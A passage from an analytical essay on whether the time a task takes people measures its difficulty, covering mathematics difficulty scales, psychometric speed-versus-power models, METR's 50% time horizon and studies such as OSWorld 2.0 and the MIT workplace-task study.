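The table leaves out the century because it is calendar time. Even so, the totals differ by a factor of nearly 80. The first row fits the definition of human time, which is the time a person with the relevant skills needs, because by then those skills include the theory. But this makes the value depend on the date, since the same conjecture might have taken the same specialist longer than a lifetime before the theory existed. The second row is the hardest to defend because many of the sixty probably tried the same ideas, so adding up their hours counts some of the work several times.

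The time one person can spend on a problem is also limited to a career, which at 2,000 hours a year for forty years is 4.8 million minutes, less than ten times the top value of the 2023 scale. No one person can finish a conjecture that needs more work than that. The recorded times for great theorems therefore come only from problems that somebody could finish within a career, and they make the hardest mathematics look shorter than it is. For a century-old conjecture that is still open, one can reasonably enter only a lower bound of a few years, with no upper bound.

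### The 2023 values beside the current figures

Typical research, the kind most mathematicians do, has the least evidence of the four levels. In a remark reproduced by Willison, Litt wrote that high-quality research takes months or years. He didn't specify whether he meant working time or calendar time, and high-quality research may well take longer than typical research. If he meant working time, one month to two years is 10,000 to 240,000 minutes, which puts the 2023 value at the very bottom of his range.

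| Level | 2023 value (minutes) | Best current figure (minutes) | Kind of figure | Within a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | 1 | 0.6 to 3 | Measured | Yes |
| AIME | None | 12 on average | Allotted | No value to compare |
| IMO | 100 | 90 on average | Allotted | Yes |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | None | About 300 per solution in the competition | Calculated from a timed contest | No value to compare |
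| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | None | About 2,400 to 10,000 | Guessed by people who know the answers | No value to compare |
| Typical research mathematics | 10,000 | 10,000 to 240,000 | Guessed | Only up to ten months of work |
| Hardest research mathematics | 1,000,000 | 360,000 to 1,200,000 | Guessed | Yes |

The scale's values for practical and transformative research and development don't describe mathematics, and none of these figures tests them.

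Three of the four mathematical values agree with the current figures within a factor of ten, and the fourth, for typical research, also agrees if Litt's "months" is more accurate than his "years". This standard is lenient, since any value from two days to ten months would count as a match for typical research. The match for school problems is more reliable than the match for the hardest problems, because PISA's timing data would have shown if a school problem took 20 minutes. For the hardest problems, the 2023 commenter relied on what he had heard, and Epoch AI's contributors guessed. They may agree because both drew on the same lore among mathematicians about how long great problems take.

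## Why a long task need not be a hard one

Even exact times for every kind of mathematics would not show whether a problem that takes eight years is harder than one that takes four weeks, or just longer. Psychologists who design mental tests have studied a small version of this question since at least the 1930s. They distinguish speed (how fast a person works) from power (how hard a problem the person can solve with unlimited time).

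### Speed and power

In 1950, the psychologist Harold Gulliksen described two idealized tests. A pure speed test has an unlimited supply of questions that everyone can answer correctly, so scores depend only on how fast people work. A pure power test gives people unlimited time for a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty, and only correct answers count. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) points out that real tests mix the two. People sometimes get easy questions wrong, and two people with equal scores may have taken very different times.

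Suppose that a hundred clerks each copy a ledger by hand, and all of them finish in 40 hours. The same clerks then try a puzzle, which ten solve in half an hour and the other ninety never solve. The ledger takes successful people 80 times as long as the puzzle (1.9 orders of magnitude), but the puzzle is far harder if difficulty is measured by the share of people who succeed.

Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, motivation, and speed*, drew one person's probability of success as a surface that falls as the task gets more difficult and rises as the person gets more time. He defined ability as the difficulty at which the person has an even chance of completing the task in infinite time, so working quickly doesn't count towards it. The ledger is a long task because a clerk's chance of having finished it is zero for nearly 40 hours, but it isn't a hard one, because the chance then jumps to certainty.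 The puzzle is hard because most clerks' chance of solving it stays near zero however long they work.

Speed and power seem to be different abilities, so someone who is quick at easy things may not be able to do hard ones. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), a review of the research, describes several experiments on this. In one, people rotated and combined geometric figures in their heads, and their speed on simple figures was uncorrelated with their chance of solving complex ones. In another, people memorised pairs of words. Those with larger vocabularies remembered more, but verbal speed helped only when the experimenters showed each pair for half a second.

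Some evidence counts against this. When psychologists gave reasoning tests with a tight time limit and with a limit 2.5 times as long, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 after correction for measurement error. Moderate time pressure therefore hardly changed who did well. But both versions used the same kinds of reasoning problem, so they didn't compare reasoning with routine work such as copying a ledger.

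### Two numbers for each question

Van der Linden's models give every test question one number for time and another for difficulty. The expected logarithm of the time *t* that a person takes is

$$\mathbb{E}(\ln t) = \beta - \tau$$

where *β* is the amount of labour in the question and *τ* is the person's speed. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

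where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people above that difficulty from people below it. The two equations have no symbol in common. Labour and difficulty may still go together in a particular test, but researchers have to find that out from the answers.

Van der Linden illustrates the difference with two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second takes longer, but anyone who can add three-digit numbers will have little trouble with the extra two-digit ones. He expects the difficulty of such a sum to depend mainly on its most challenging operation. But the times for all the operations add up, so a task can become a hundred times longer without containing anything harder.

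The Canadian PISA data show the same thing with real pupils. About 70% of them earned full credit on each of two mathematics questions, yet the median time was 38 seconds for one and 153 seconds for the other. For pupils with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, Majumdar and Bhaktha's model predicted median times of 45 and 183 seconds. Equally difficult questions in a single school test can differ about fourfold (0.6 orders of magnitude) in the time they take.

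### Where the time goes

Copying a ledger takes a long time because it has many entries. None of them requires an idea, so a cleverer clerk would hardly finish sooner. The number of entries can still make the job difficult if the copy has to be perfect. A clerk who makes one slip per thousand entries has only a 0.7% chance of copying 5,000 without a mistake. But a second clerk who compares the copy with the original can correct most of the slips, which makes the job longer and the result more reliable.

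A mathematician who takes two years to find a one-page proof has usually spent the time searching, and a colleague could check the proof in an hour. Suppose there are a hundred plausible approaches, each takes a week to test, and only one works. Trying them in random order takes about 50 weeks on average, but a lucky mathematician succeeds in the first week and an unlucky one in the hundredth. The unlucky one takes a hundred times as long to find the same proof, even though the two are equally able.

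Ability shortens a search but not the copying of a ledger. Someone with the judgement to rule out ninety of the approaches in advance needs five and a half weeks on average, while someone who would never think of the right approach can search for ever without finding it. Some searches require little judgement, though. Litt told Epoch AI that when he looks for a mathematical construction, trying a few things can take days even if it needs very little cleverness.

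Missing knowledge can also make an easy task long. One commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* remembered, without being sure of the details, a problem from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. It asked for a proof of a thinly disguised version of Hölder's inequality, a textbook result. The commenter pointed this out in a couple of lines and got no credit, because the examiners wanted a proof from something more basic. The problem was trivial for anyone who knew the theorem and could cite it.

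In research, people may cite any theorem they know. Suppose a specialist proves a lemma in 20 minutes using a theorem from her field, while an equally able colleague from another field needs three working weeks to find and learn that theorem. Their times differ by 2.6 orders of magnitude. METR's convention of leaving out training would give the lemma 20 minutes, but someone has to decide which theorems count as training. Experts can even differ on which of two problems takes them longer. Litt said that some mathematicians are much better than he is overall, yet probably couldn't prove his theorems in the time he took, because they approach mathematics differently.

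The national coaches who choose the IMO problems try to limit the advantage of knowledge by rejecting problems that resemble ones from older contests. According to Chen, FrontierMath's contributors instead imagined a solver who can run programs and consult a large amount of reference text, so they had no reason to limit how much knowledge or computation a problem required. An hour on FrontierMath may therefore include much more looking up and calculating than an hour at the olympiad.

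Waiting is the last common reason that a task takes a long time, and it matters more in laboratories than in mathematics. A biologist might spend 20 minutes preparing a culture, leave it to grow for two weeks, and read the result in half an hour. The experiment takes about 400 times as long as the 50 minutes of work. Human working time excludes the two weeks, provided the biologist can do something else meanwhile, but people who estimate a project's length from memory may well include them.

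These sources of length make some comparisons almost meaningless. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's approach, contrasts Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to traverse the Northwest Passage. Shannon was searching for a theory, while Amundsen's ship spent the winters stuck in ice, so it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Yet a forecaster using a logarithmic scale would treat the two tasks as practically the same length, because they are only 0.2 orders of magnitude apart.

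One way to separate difficulty from length is to ask how much a hint would help. No hint would speed up the ledger or the bacteria, but a single sentence might cut the search for the one-page proof from a year to a day, and the name "Hölder" would be enough for the Putnam problem. One could therefore measure difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that a competent but unimaginative solver needs to finish. The ledger would rightly score zero. However, nobody can write the hint until somebody has solved the problem, so the measure can't be used on the unsolved problems that forecasters care about most.

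### Litt's objection

Litt said that solving time is "not a great way to think about difficulty". He thinks professional mathematicians would take longer than contestants on many of the olympiad's problems, because they would be less motivated and would fiddle around. Contestants know that a small set of techniques will be enough, whereas researchers are used to trying everything, including working out examples on a computer.

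In Thurstone's account, motivation affects how fast people work but not how difficult a problem they can solve. A professor may take three hours over a problem that a student solves in one and still be the better mathematician. In the PISA data, more able pupils tended to work more slowly. Across the tests that van der Linden reviewed, the correlation between ability and speed ranged from −0.65 to 0.30. He suspects that able people speed up when time is short and slow down when they have plenty.

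Slow professors alone would distort the 2023 scale only slightly. If they took three times as long as contestants, the olympiad would move up by half an order of magnitude. Litt's other point is more damaging. He thinks difficulty is often best judged from the finished proof, which may turn out not to have been hard at all. A commenter under *The “Length” of “Horizons”* added that even the finished solution can mislead, because the solver may have missed an easier one. Any measure based on how one person solved a problem can therefore overstate its difficulty.

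Litt sees a danger in judging difficulty afterwards, because people can dismiss any proof as easy once a machine has found it. Forecasters also need to rank tasks before anyone has done them. Experts can at least guess in advance how long a task would take a human.

Litt still thinks time matters. He said he rarely has a brilliant idea that simply solves a problem, and that when one does arrive in the middle of the night, he has usually had to "marinate in the problem for months". In his view, a new technique may be a hundred known things put together, and putting them together takes time, though he isn't sure whether it takes anything else. He also uses solving times as shorthand himself. In the remark that Willison reproduced, he compared the times for olympiad problems and research to warn against reading too much into the gold medals.

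### Six problems with the same allowance

The 2025 olympiad shows how much difficulty can vary within the same time limit. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, which runs in steps of five up to 50. Epoch AI combined his ratings with those of Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares pupils for contests, to put several contests on one ten-point scale. The last column of the table summarizes Epoch AI's description of what each problem required of a human solver.

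| Problem | Chen's rating | Ten-point scale | What a solver needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | A single insight |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | A long grind through geometry |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | The obvious approach, carried through |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | A fair amount of case-by-case analysis |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | The obvious approach, carried through |
| 6 | 50 | 9 | Creativity, abstraction and a long solution |

Since 2000, Chen has given only two other olympiad problems a 50. This scale and the ten-point scale both rank problems by expert judgement and have no unit, so the rating doesn't mean that problem 6 was ten times as hard as problem 1. On the ten-point scale, the same two problems score 9 and 7.

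The 90 minutes per problem is an average, and contestants can divide each session as they like, but nobody can spend more than the session's four and a half hours on one problem. If a contestant solves problem 1 in 20 minutes, a successful attempt at problem 6 can last at most about 14 times as long. Most of the difference in difficulty has to appear as failures rather than as longer times, and a method that times only successful attempts ignores failures.

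Problems 1 and 2 also show that insight isn't always the hard part. In problem 1, the solver had to notice that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces the problem to a small case. Chen rated this step as much easier than the laborious routine work in problem 2. Whether routine work is easier than finding an idea therefore depends on the task.

### "Prove or disprove"

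The 2023 commenters discussed two advantages that olympiad contestants have over researchers. Contestants know that the statement they have to prove is true and that it has a proof of no more than a page.

Christiano thought that having to "prove or disprove" a statement only about doubles the work. A mathematician could look for a proof on odd days and a counterexample on even days. If the proof takes 30 days of work, she has it after about 60, so not knowing whether the statement was true has doubled her time, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. She may finish sooner, because failed attempts at a counterexample often show why a statement is true. Christiano granted that people are sometimes slowed down more for psychological reasons.

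He also mentioned that research involves many problems of other kinds, which is a larger concession than it looks, because researchers often have to find out which statement to prove. If a conjecture has 20 plausible versions, each with slightly different assumptions, and the mathematician has to try to prove and disprove every one, the factor is 40 instead of 2. That is 1.6 orders of magnitude, most of the distance between the olympiad and typical research on the 2023 scale. The work on different versions would overlap, so the real factor should be lower than 40, but it could easily exceed 2.

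The page limit helps contestants too. They know a short solution exists, so they can abandon an approach once it gets complicated. A researcher whose approach gets complicated can't tell whether it has failed or needs another month.

One commenter considered some research easier than the harder olympiad problems, especially in areas with so much to read that few people know many of the results. Such research takes a long time to prepare for, but may then require less ingenuity than the problems olympiad contestants work on for an afternoon.

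Litt's interview offers some support. He judged that the open problems AI systems had helped to solve by then were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem. He also described a mildly interesting conjecture as one that somebody has stated in print and that somebody, he hopes, has thought about for at least a few hours. Such a conjecture can stay open for twenty years without being difficult, because nobody has spent a week working on it.

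Christiano himself thought the gap between very easy problems and problems designed to be challenging and to require novel thinking was more important than the gap between school and research. On that view, olympiad problems belong with research, and the hundredfold step from school exercises to the olympiad matters more than the hundredfold step from the olympiad to research.

### Time as an average

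The time a single task takes can be a misleading sign of its difficulty, but time can still be informative across many tasks. Harder test questions tend to take longer. Van der Linden reports correlations between difficulty and time of 0.65 for an arithmetic test used by the US armed forces, 0.51 for a test of Dutch as a foreign language and 0.30 for an accountancy exam. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) found a similar relation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.43. The exception is the quantitative section of the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, where the correlation was −0.33, meaning that harder questions tended to take less time.

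These correlations are modest partly because the questions in one test all take a similar amount of time. The PISA median times span a factor of five, while METR's task times span a factor of about 10,000. If a test with a correlation of 0.5 were extended to tasks whose times spread five times as widely on a logarithmic scale, with the same relation and the same scatter around it, the correlation would rise to 0.94. Errors in individual task times also matter less over a wide range. According to METR, adding random noise to its task times barely changed its results.

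Ratings of school and contest mathematics follow this pattern. Ordinary school word problems rate 1 on the ten-point scale, AIME questions average 3.9, and the six problems of the 2025 IMO average 7.7. The corresponding times are about 1.4, 12 and 90 minutes. Each step makes the problems roughly eight times as long and adds three or four points, even though problems with the same allowance can differ by two points or more. (The two measures aren't fully independent, because examiners allow more time when they set harder problems.)

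Defenders of METR's measure make a similar argument in the replies to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. They regard the link between human working time and AI performance as an observed pattern, which can be useful even if no theory explains it. The essay accepts that longer tasks are often harder when other things are equal, but objects that other things are rarely equal.

Averaging cancels random differences between tasks, but not differences that grow or shrink systematically along the scale. The 2023 scale puts typical practical research and development at 1,000 minutes, ten times as long as an olympiad problem. If nine tenths of a typical engineering project is routine work, only 100 minutes of hard thinking remain, as much as in one olympiad problem. The tenfold difference would then come entirely from routine work, and averaging over more projects would not remove it.

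## How well human time predicts machine failure

A pocket calculator is a simple counterexample to the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. A person multiplying by hand multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so 99,999 times 99,999 takes 25 small multiplications and 9,876,543,210 times 12 takes 20. A calculator with a ten-digit display succeeds or fails depending on the length of the answer. It gets the first problem right, because the answer has ten digits, and fails on the second, whose answer has twelve.

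The 2023 scale assumes that tasks with a longer human time also have a higher machine difficulty, meaning that AI systems, unlike calculators, are less likely to succeed at them. METR's method makes the same assumption. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR ranks tasks by the time people take and then ranks AI systems by the tasks they can complete. If the order of the tasks doesn't match their machine difficulty, the ranking of AI systems means little. Several groups have tested the assumption by giving AI systems many tasks with known human times and counting the failures, with quite different results.

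### The 50% time horizon

METR reduces the results of such a test to one number, the 50% time horizon. This is the human time of tasks at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. To find it, METR runs the system several times on each task and fits a curve with the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *k* is a slope that expresses how strongly success depends on length. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when the two chances are equal, which happens when *t* equals *h*. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the log-odds fall by *k* each time the human time doubles.

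In METR's data, *k* averages about 0.6. If a system has a two-hour horizon, a task that takes people eight hours is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. That means about 0.3 successes for every failure, or a 23% chance of success. For a 30-minute task, the log-odds are +1.2 and the chance is 77%.

A user who wants an 80% chance of success needs log-odds of 1.39, which means choosing a task 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes long. Among the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At 99%, the equation gives 36 seconds, but METR warns that measuring such a horizon would require about 300 highly varied and almost error-free tasks at each length. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that nobody should be surprised that people still do many tasks much shorter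 than an hour, and users' need for reliability is one reason.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system spends on them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks near the horizon, the outcome depended on something other than length.

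### METR's software tasks

The strongest evidence that human time predicts machine failure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who ran 16 AI systems, about eight times each, on METR's original 170 tasks. They averaged each task's success rate across all the systems. The logarithm of human time accounted for 80% to 83% of the variation in these averages.

Part of that strength comes from the wide range of lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded essentially every time on the tasks that take people less than a minute, 58% of the time on the main group of longer tasks, and 4% of the time on seven eight-hour research-engineering tasks. But the shortest tasks only require the system to pick an option or fill in a blank, while the others require it to work in a computer environment. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the success rate at the boundary, so some of the apparent effect of length comes from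 this change in format.

Some of the variation that human time doesn't explain is systematic. After Kwa and colleagues allowed for task length, different AI systems still tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. Some tasks are therefore harder for AI systems in general than their length suggests.

#### Messier tasks

Messiness is one candidate for the missing factor. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work awkward, such as unclear scoring, mistakes that can't be undone and surroundings that change during the task. They gave each task longer than about a minute one point for each feature it had. Among tasks of the same length, the average success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point.

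The tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness and none scored above 8, but Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If success rates kept declining at the same rate, they would fall another 47 percentage points between 3.2 points and 9, but nobody has tested this. The effect of messiness may also be exaggerated, because the researchers chose features that they expected the AI systems of the time to struggle with. Success rates rose about equally fast on the messier and the cleaner tasks. On tasks of under an hour, both rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

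Making a task messier can even help a machine while slowing people down. One of METR's tasks was to find a fact in a folder of documents. The researchers made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones, and by no longer saying which report contained the answer. People's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely. This result comes from only one task.

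#### Whose time fits the results

How well human time predicts machine failure also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave three AI systems the issues from METR's own repository that had taken contractors much longer than maintainers. One issue, adding comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but the AI systems failed to complete it in 30 attempts. With a slope of 0.6 and o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the equation gives o1 an 86% chance of success on a five-minute task. A contractor had needed 93 minutes for the same issue, and the chance falls to 32% for a task of that length. Across the issues, the systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

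METR's evidence therefore supports using outsiders' working times to predict machine failure, whereas the research values on the 2023 scale probably describe insiders' times. However, the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

#### More tasks

When METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, it removed 15, added 73 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more roughly doubled. The new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error, but some rose and others fell. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times as long, though neither system had changed. METR thinks the enlarged collection probably has a slightly different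 mix of difficulty.

A horizon can also obscure irregular results. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, but the system succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. With a slope of 0.6, the equation would predict about 42% and 29%. The post warns against drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. That warning is fair for one system's horizon, but the general tendency for success to fall with task length rests on many more tasks and systems.

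### Science questions, videos and computer use

METR later collected results from nine existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to see whether the relation holds outside its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* treats a horizon as meaningful only if success depends strongly enough on task length. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if most systems had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

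Human time was strongly related to model failure on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that the harder problems in this set differ in more than length. If so, human time predicts failure well there partly because problem-setters also make long problems harder in other ways, and it might predict failure less well on programming tasks not written for contests.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on questions that took people longer, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly any worse on them. When a system answers most questions correctly, its failures may come from faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge, and neither is necessarily more common in questions that take people longer. METR treats this result as noisy because the set is small and its questions take similar amounts of time.

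Video length only weakly predicts whether a model will answer questions about a video correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If success kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To test whether this was because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labeled with how much of the video was relevant. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero.

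The length of a video doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone with a video player can skip to the right scene and answer a question about an hour of footage in two minutes. METR found no readily available record of how long people take to answer, so these results are a warning against using a substitute that only sounds like human time. The warning also applies to price. On a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relation to o1's success, although price ought to reflect the hours an engineer expects to work. METR hasn't been able to explain this.

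#### Different horizons for different work

Even if task length predicts failure within each kind of work, horizons can differ greatly between kinds. In 2025, METR put the horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions at 50 to 200 minutes or more, and those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours in software and two minutes in computer use. With a slope of 0.6 for both, it would have a 97% chance of success on a two-minute software task and a 50% chance on a two-minute computer-use task. (METR had no results by length for the computer-use tasks, so it assumed this slope for them.) Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was also short, at about two minutes.

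This is partly reassuring for the 2023 scale, since software and contest mathematics had similar horizons. But a 100-fold difference is as large as the gap the scale puts between school problems and the olympiad. A forecast based on progress in mathematics could be wrong by that much about research that also requires operating instruments or unfamiliar programs.

The gap on short computer tasks has since narrowed. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a corrected version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take people around two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 uses longer tasks, and the best system completed 20.6% of them.

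*OSWorld 2.0* also compared difficulty for people and for AI systems task by task. It called a task easy for people if they needed less than half an hour and hard if they needed more than two hours. It called a task hard for AI if the average score of five systems, including partial credit, was below 0.3.

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for the AI systems |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
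| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The share rises with human time, as the premise predicts, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for the AI systems. These percentages are multiples of one ninth, and most of the 108 tasks take people over an hour, so the group that was easy for people must contain 9, 18 or 27 tasks. In a group this small, a few different results could change the percentages considerably.

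Human time predicts failure better when only finished tasks count as successes than when partial credit is given. The two leading systems finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No system finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer one. Partial scores, however, stayed high even on the longest tasks.

### Workplace tasks judged by workers

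The largest study found a much weaker relation than METR did. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They wrote about 12,000 specific examples of these tasks and had 41 language models attempt them. Workers with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

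The models reached that standard 60% of the time. On tasks that took humans ten times longer, the log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. For the leading models of mid-2024, the fitted success rate was 67% on tasks of about six minutes and still 44% on tasks of about five days. The decline was clear in about half of the 22 occupational groups but statistically indistinguishable from zero in the rest, including law and most of healthcare.

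Mertens and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to METR's data and found a decline of 1.08, four times as steep. The next table converts these results into the slope *k* of METR's equation and shows what each would mean for a system that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of a given length.

| Data | Slope *k* per doubling | Success rate at ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average for single AI systems | 0.6 | 17% |
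| METR's tasks, all systems together | 0.33 | 34% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, by length of video | About 0.14 | 48% |
| Workplace tasks, all models together | 0.08 | 53% |

The video slope assumes typical lengths of 1 and 42 minutes. The first two rows probably differ because combining strong and weak models blurs the point where each begins to fail. Combining models doesn't explain the last row, though, because Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model, and few of those curves were much steeper.

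A time horizon for these workplace tasks would be meaningless by METR's own criterion. In late 2025, leading models succeeded just over 70% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, but reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes. A difference of ten percentage points in success rate thus corresponded to an 18-fold difference in task length. With METR's slope of 0.6, it would correspond to about a twofold difference. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success rates change rather than how long the feasible tasks are.

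#### Possible faults in the ratings

Several features of the study could have made the decline look shallower than it is. One is that workers estimated the human times, and random errors in their estimates would flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated that typical estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a decline as steep as the one METR found. Errors that large seem unlikely, since METR's check of experts' estimates implies a typical error of about a factor of two.

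The grading is a more serious concern. Raters judged the finished text without anyone trying to use it. A mistake in an engineering plan that would take a person 20 hours is easier to overlook than one in a short email. If raters missed more errors in the answers to long tasks, success would seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. METR has some evidence that such judgements can be unreliable. When contractors graded solutions to issues from METR's repository, their scores had a correlation of only 50% to 60%, compared with about 90% for the maintainers. The raters in the MIT study knew their occupations but had not worked on the projects described.

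Preparing the tasks may also have removed much of what makes long work difficult. Each prompt had to include all the necessary information, whereas someone who spends a week on a report may spend most of it finding things out. The selection also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least a tenth of the time, which probably excluded many long tasks that language models would do badly. The 700-word limit on answers, by contrast, is likely to have hurt the models most on long tasks, although 84% of the answers stayed below 600 words.

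None of this shows that the real decline is steep. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that METR's tasks usually have one correct result, such as a repaired bug, while many different versions of a workplace memo can be good enough. The decline was only 0.29 for computer and mathematical occupations, almost the same as in the whole sample, so the choice of occupations can't explain the gap with METR. The form of the tasks and the method of grading are more likely causes.

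### Why some short tasks are hard for machines

AI systems may fail more often on long tasks because these contain more steps that depend on each other. Suppose each step takes a person a minute, an AI system gets 99% of steps right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The system's chance of success is then 50% on a 69-minute task and less than 1% on an eight-hour task. On this explanation, human time predicts failure because it roughly measures the number of steps.

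Human time should predict machine failure less well when longer tasks don't involve more steps. METR suspects this happens with videos, since a question about an hour of footage may depend on only two or three scenes. An office memo might be similar, because one clumsy paragraph doesn't make the next one wrong.

Extra steps also reduce success less when a system can repair its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 attempts, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the AI systems spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors, which may be one reason they almost never finished the longest tasks.

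Training changes which parts of a task are hard. METR's recordings show contractors spending more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up a particular network connection. A language model trained on the manuals needs almost no time for this, so a task that takes people a long time because they have to look things up can still be easy for a machine. AI companies also train their systems on tasks that a program can mark. METR's tasks are of this kind, and METR acknowledges that results on them are likely to overestimate how well AI systems do at real work.

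Human time can understate how hard a task is for a machine when the task depends on perception, because people see and point with so little effort that it barely adds to their time. One task in OSWorld 2.0 includes an advertisement that drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking. An AI system takes a screenshot and decides where to click, but the button has moved by the time it does. METR's main tasks can all be done by editing text, so the strong correlation in its data comes from tasks where this difficulty rarely arises.

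The last likely cause is how easily a worker can check the result. Two of the tasks that were hardest for AI systems relative to their length required them to identify a hidden mathematical function when they could not test guesses freely. Half of o1's failures in the sample came from giving up early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. METR also reports that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

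These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. One analyst had a language model score METR's longer tasks on about 25 properties, including closeness to training data and ease of checking, and compared the scores with the variation in AI success that human time did not explain. Hardly any of the properties showed a clear relation to it. They may matter more across different kinds of work than within METR's fairly uniform set of tasks.

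### Working backwards from machine results

If human time predicts machine failure, it should also be possible to estimate human time from machine failures. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tried this using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, with AI systems as the test-takers. A task that even strong systems fail gets a high difficulty, and a system that succeeds at difficult tasks gets a high ability. This step doesn't use human times, whereas METR's method uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty from the start.

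Liu and colleagues then compared the estimated difficulties with METR's human times for its original 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose nearly linearly with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. For a new task estimated to be two units harder than one that takes people an hour, the method predicts a human time of about five hours.

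They tested such predictions on tasks they had not used to draw the line. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues with estimated time ranges, the predicted times rose from each range to the next and matched the ranges better than estimates by two leading language models did. For Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time. The recorded time is that of the first successful solution in a competition, which is presumably faster than a typical professional's, so the close match in absolute terms may be partly luck. Liu and colleagues also left out challenges that no AI system had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. This seriously limits forecasting, because the method would have the same problem with research that no system can yet do.

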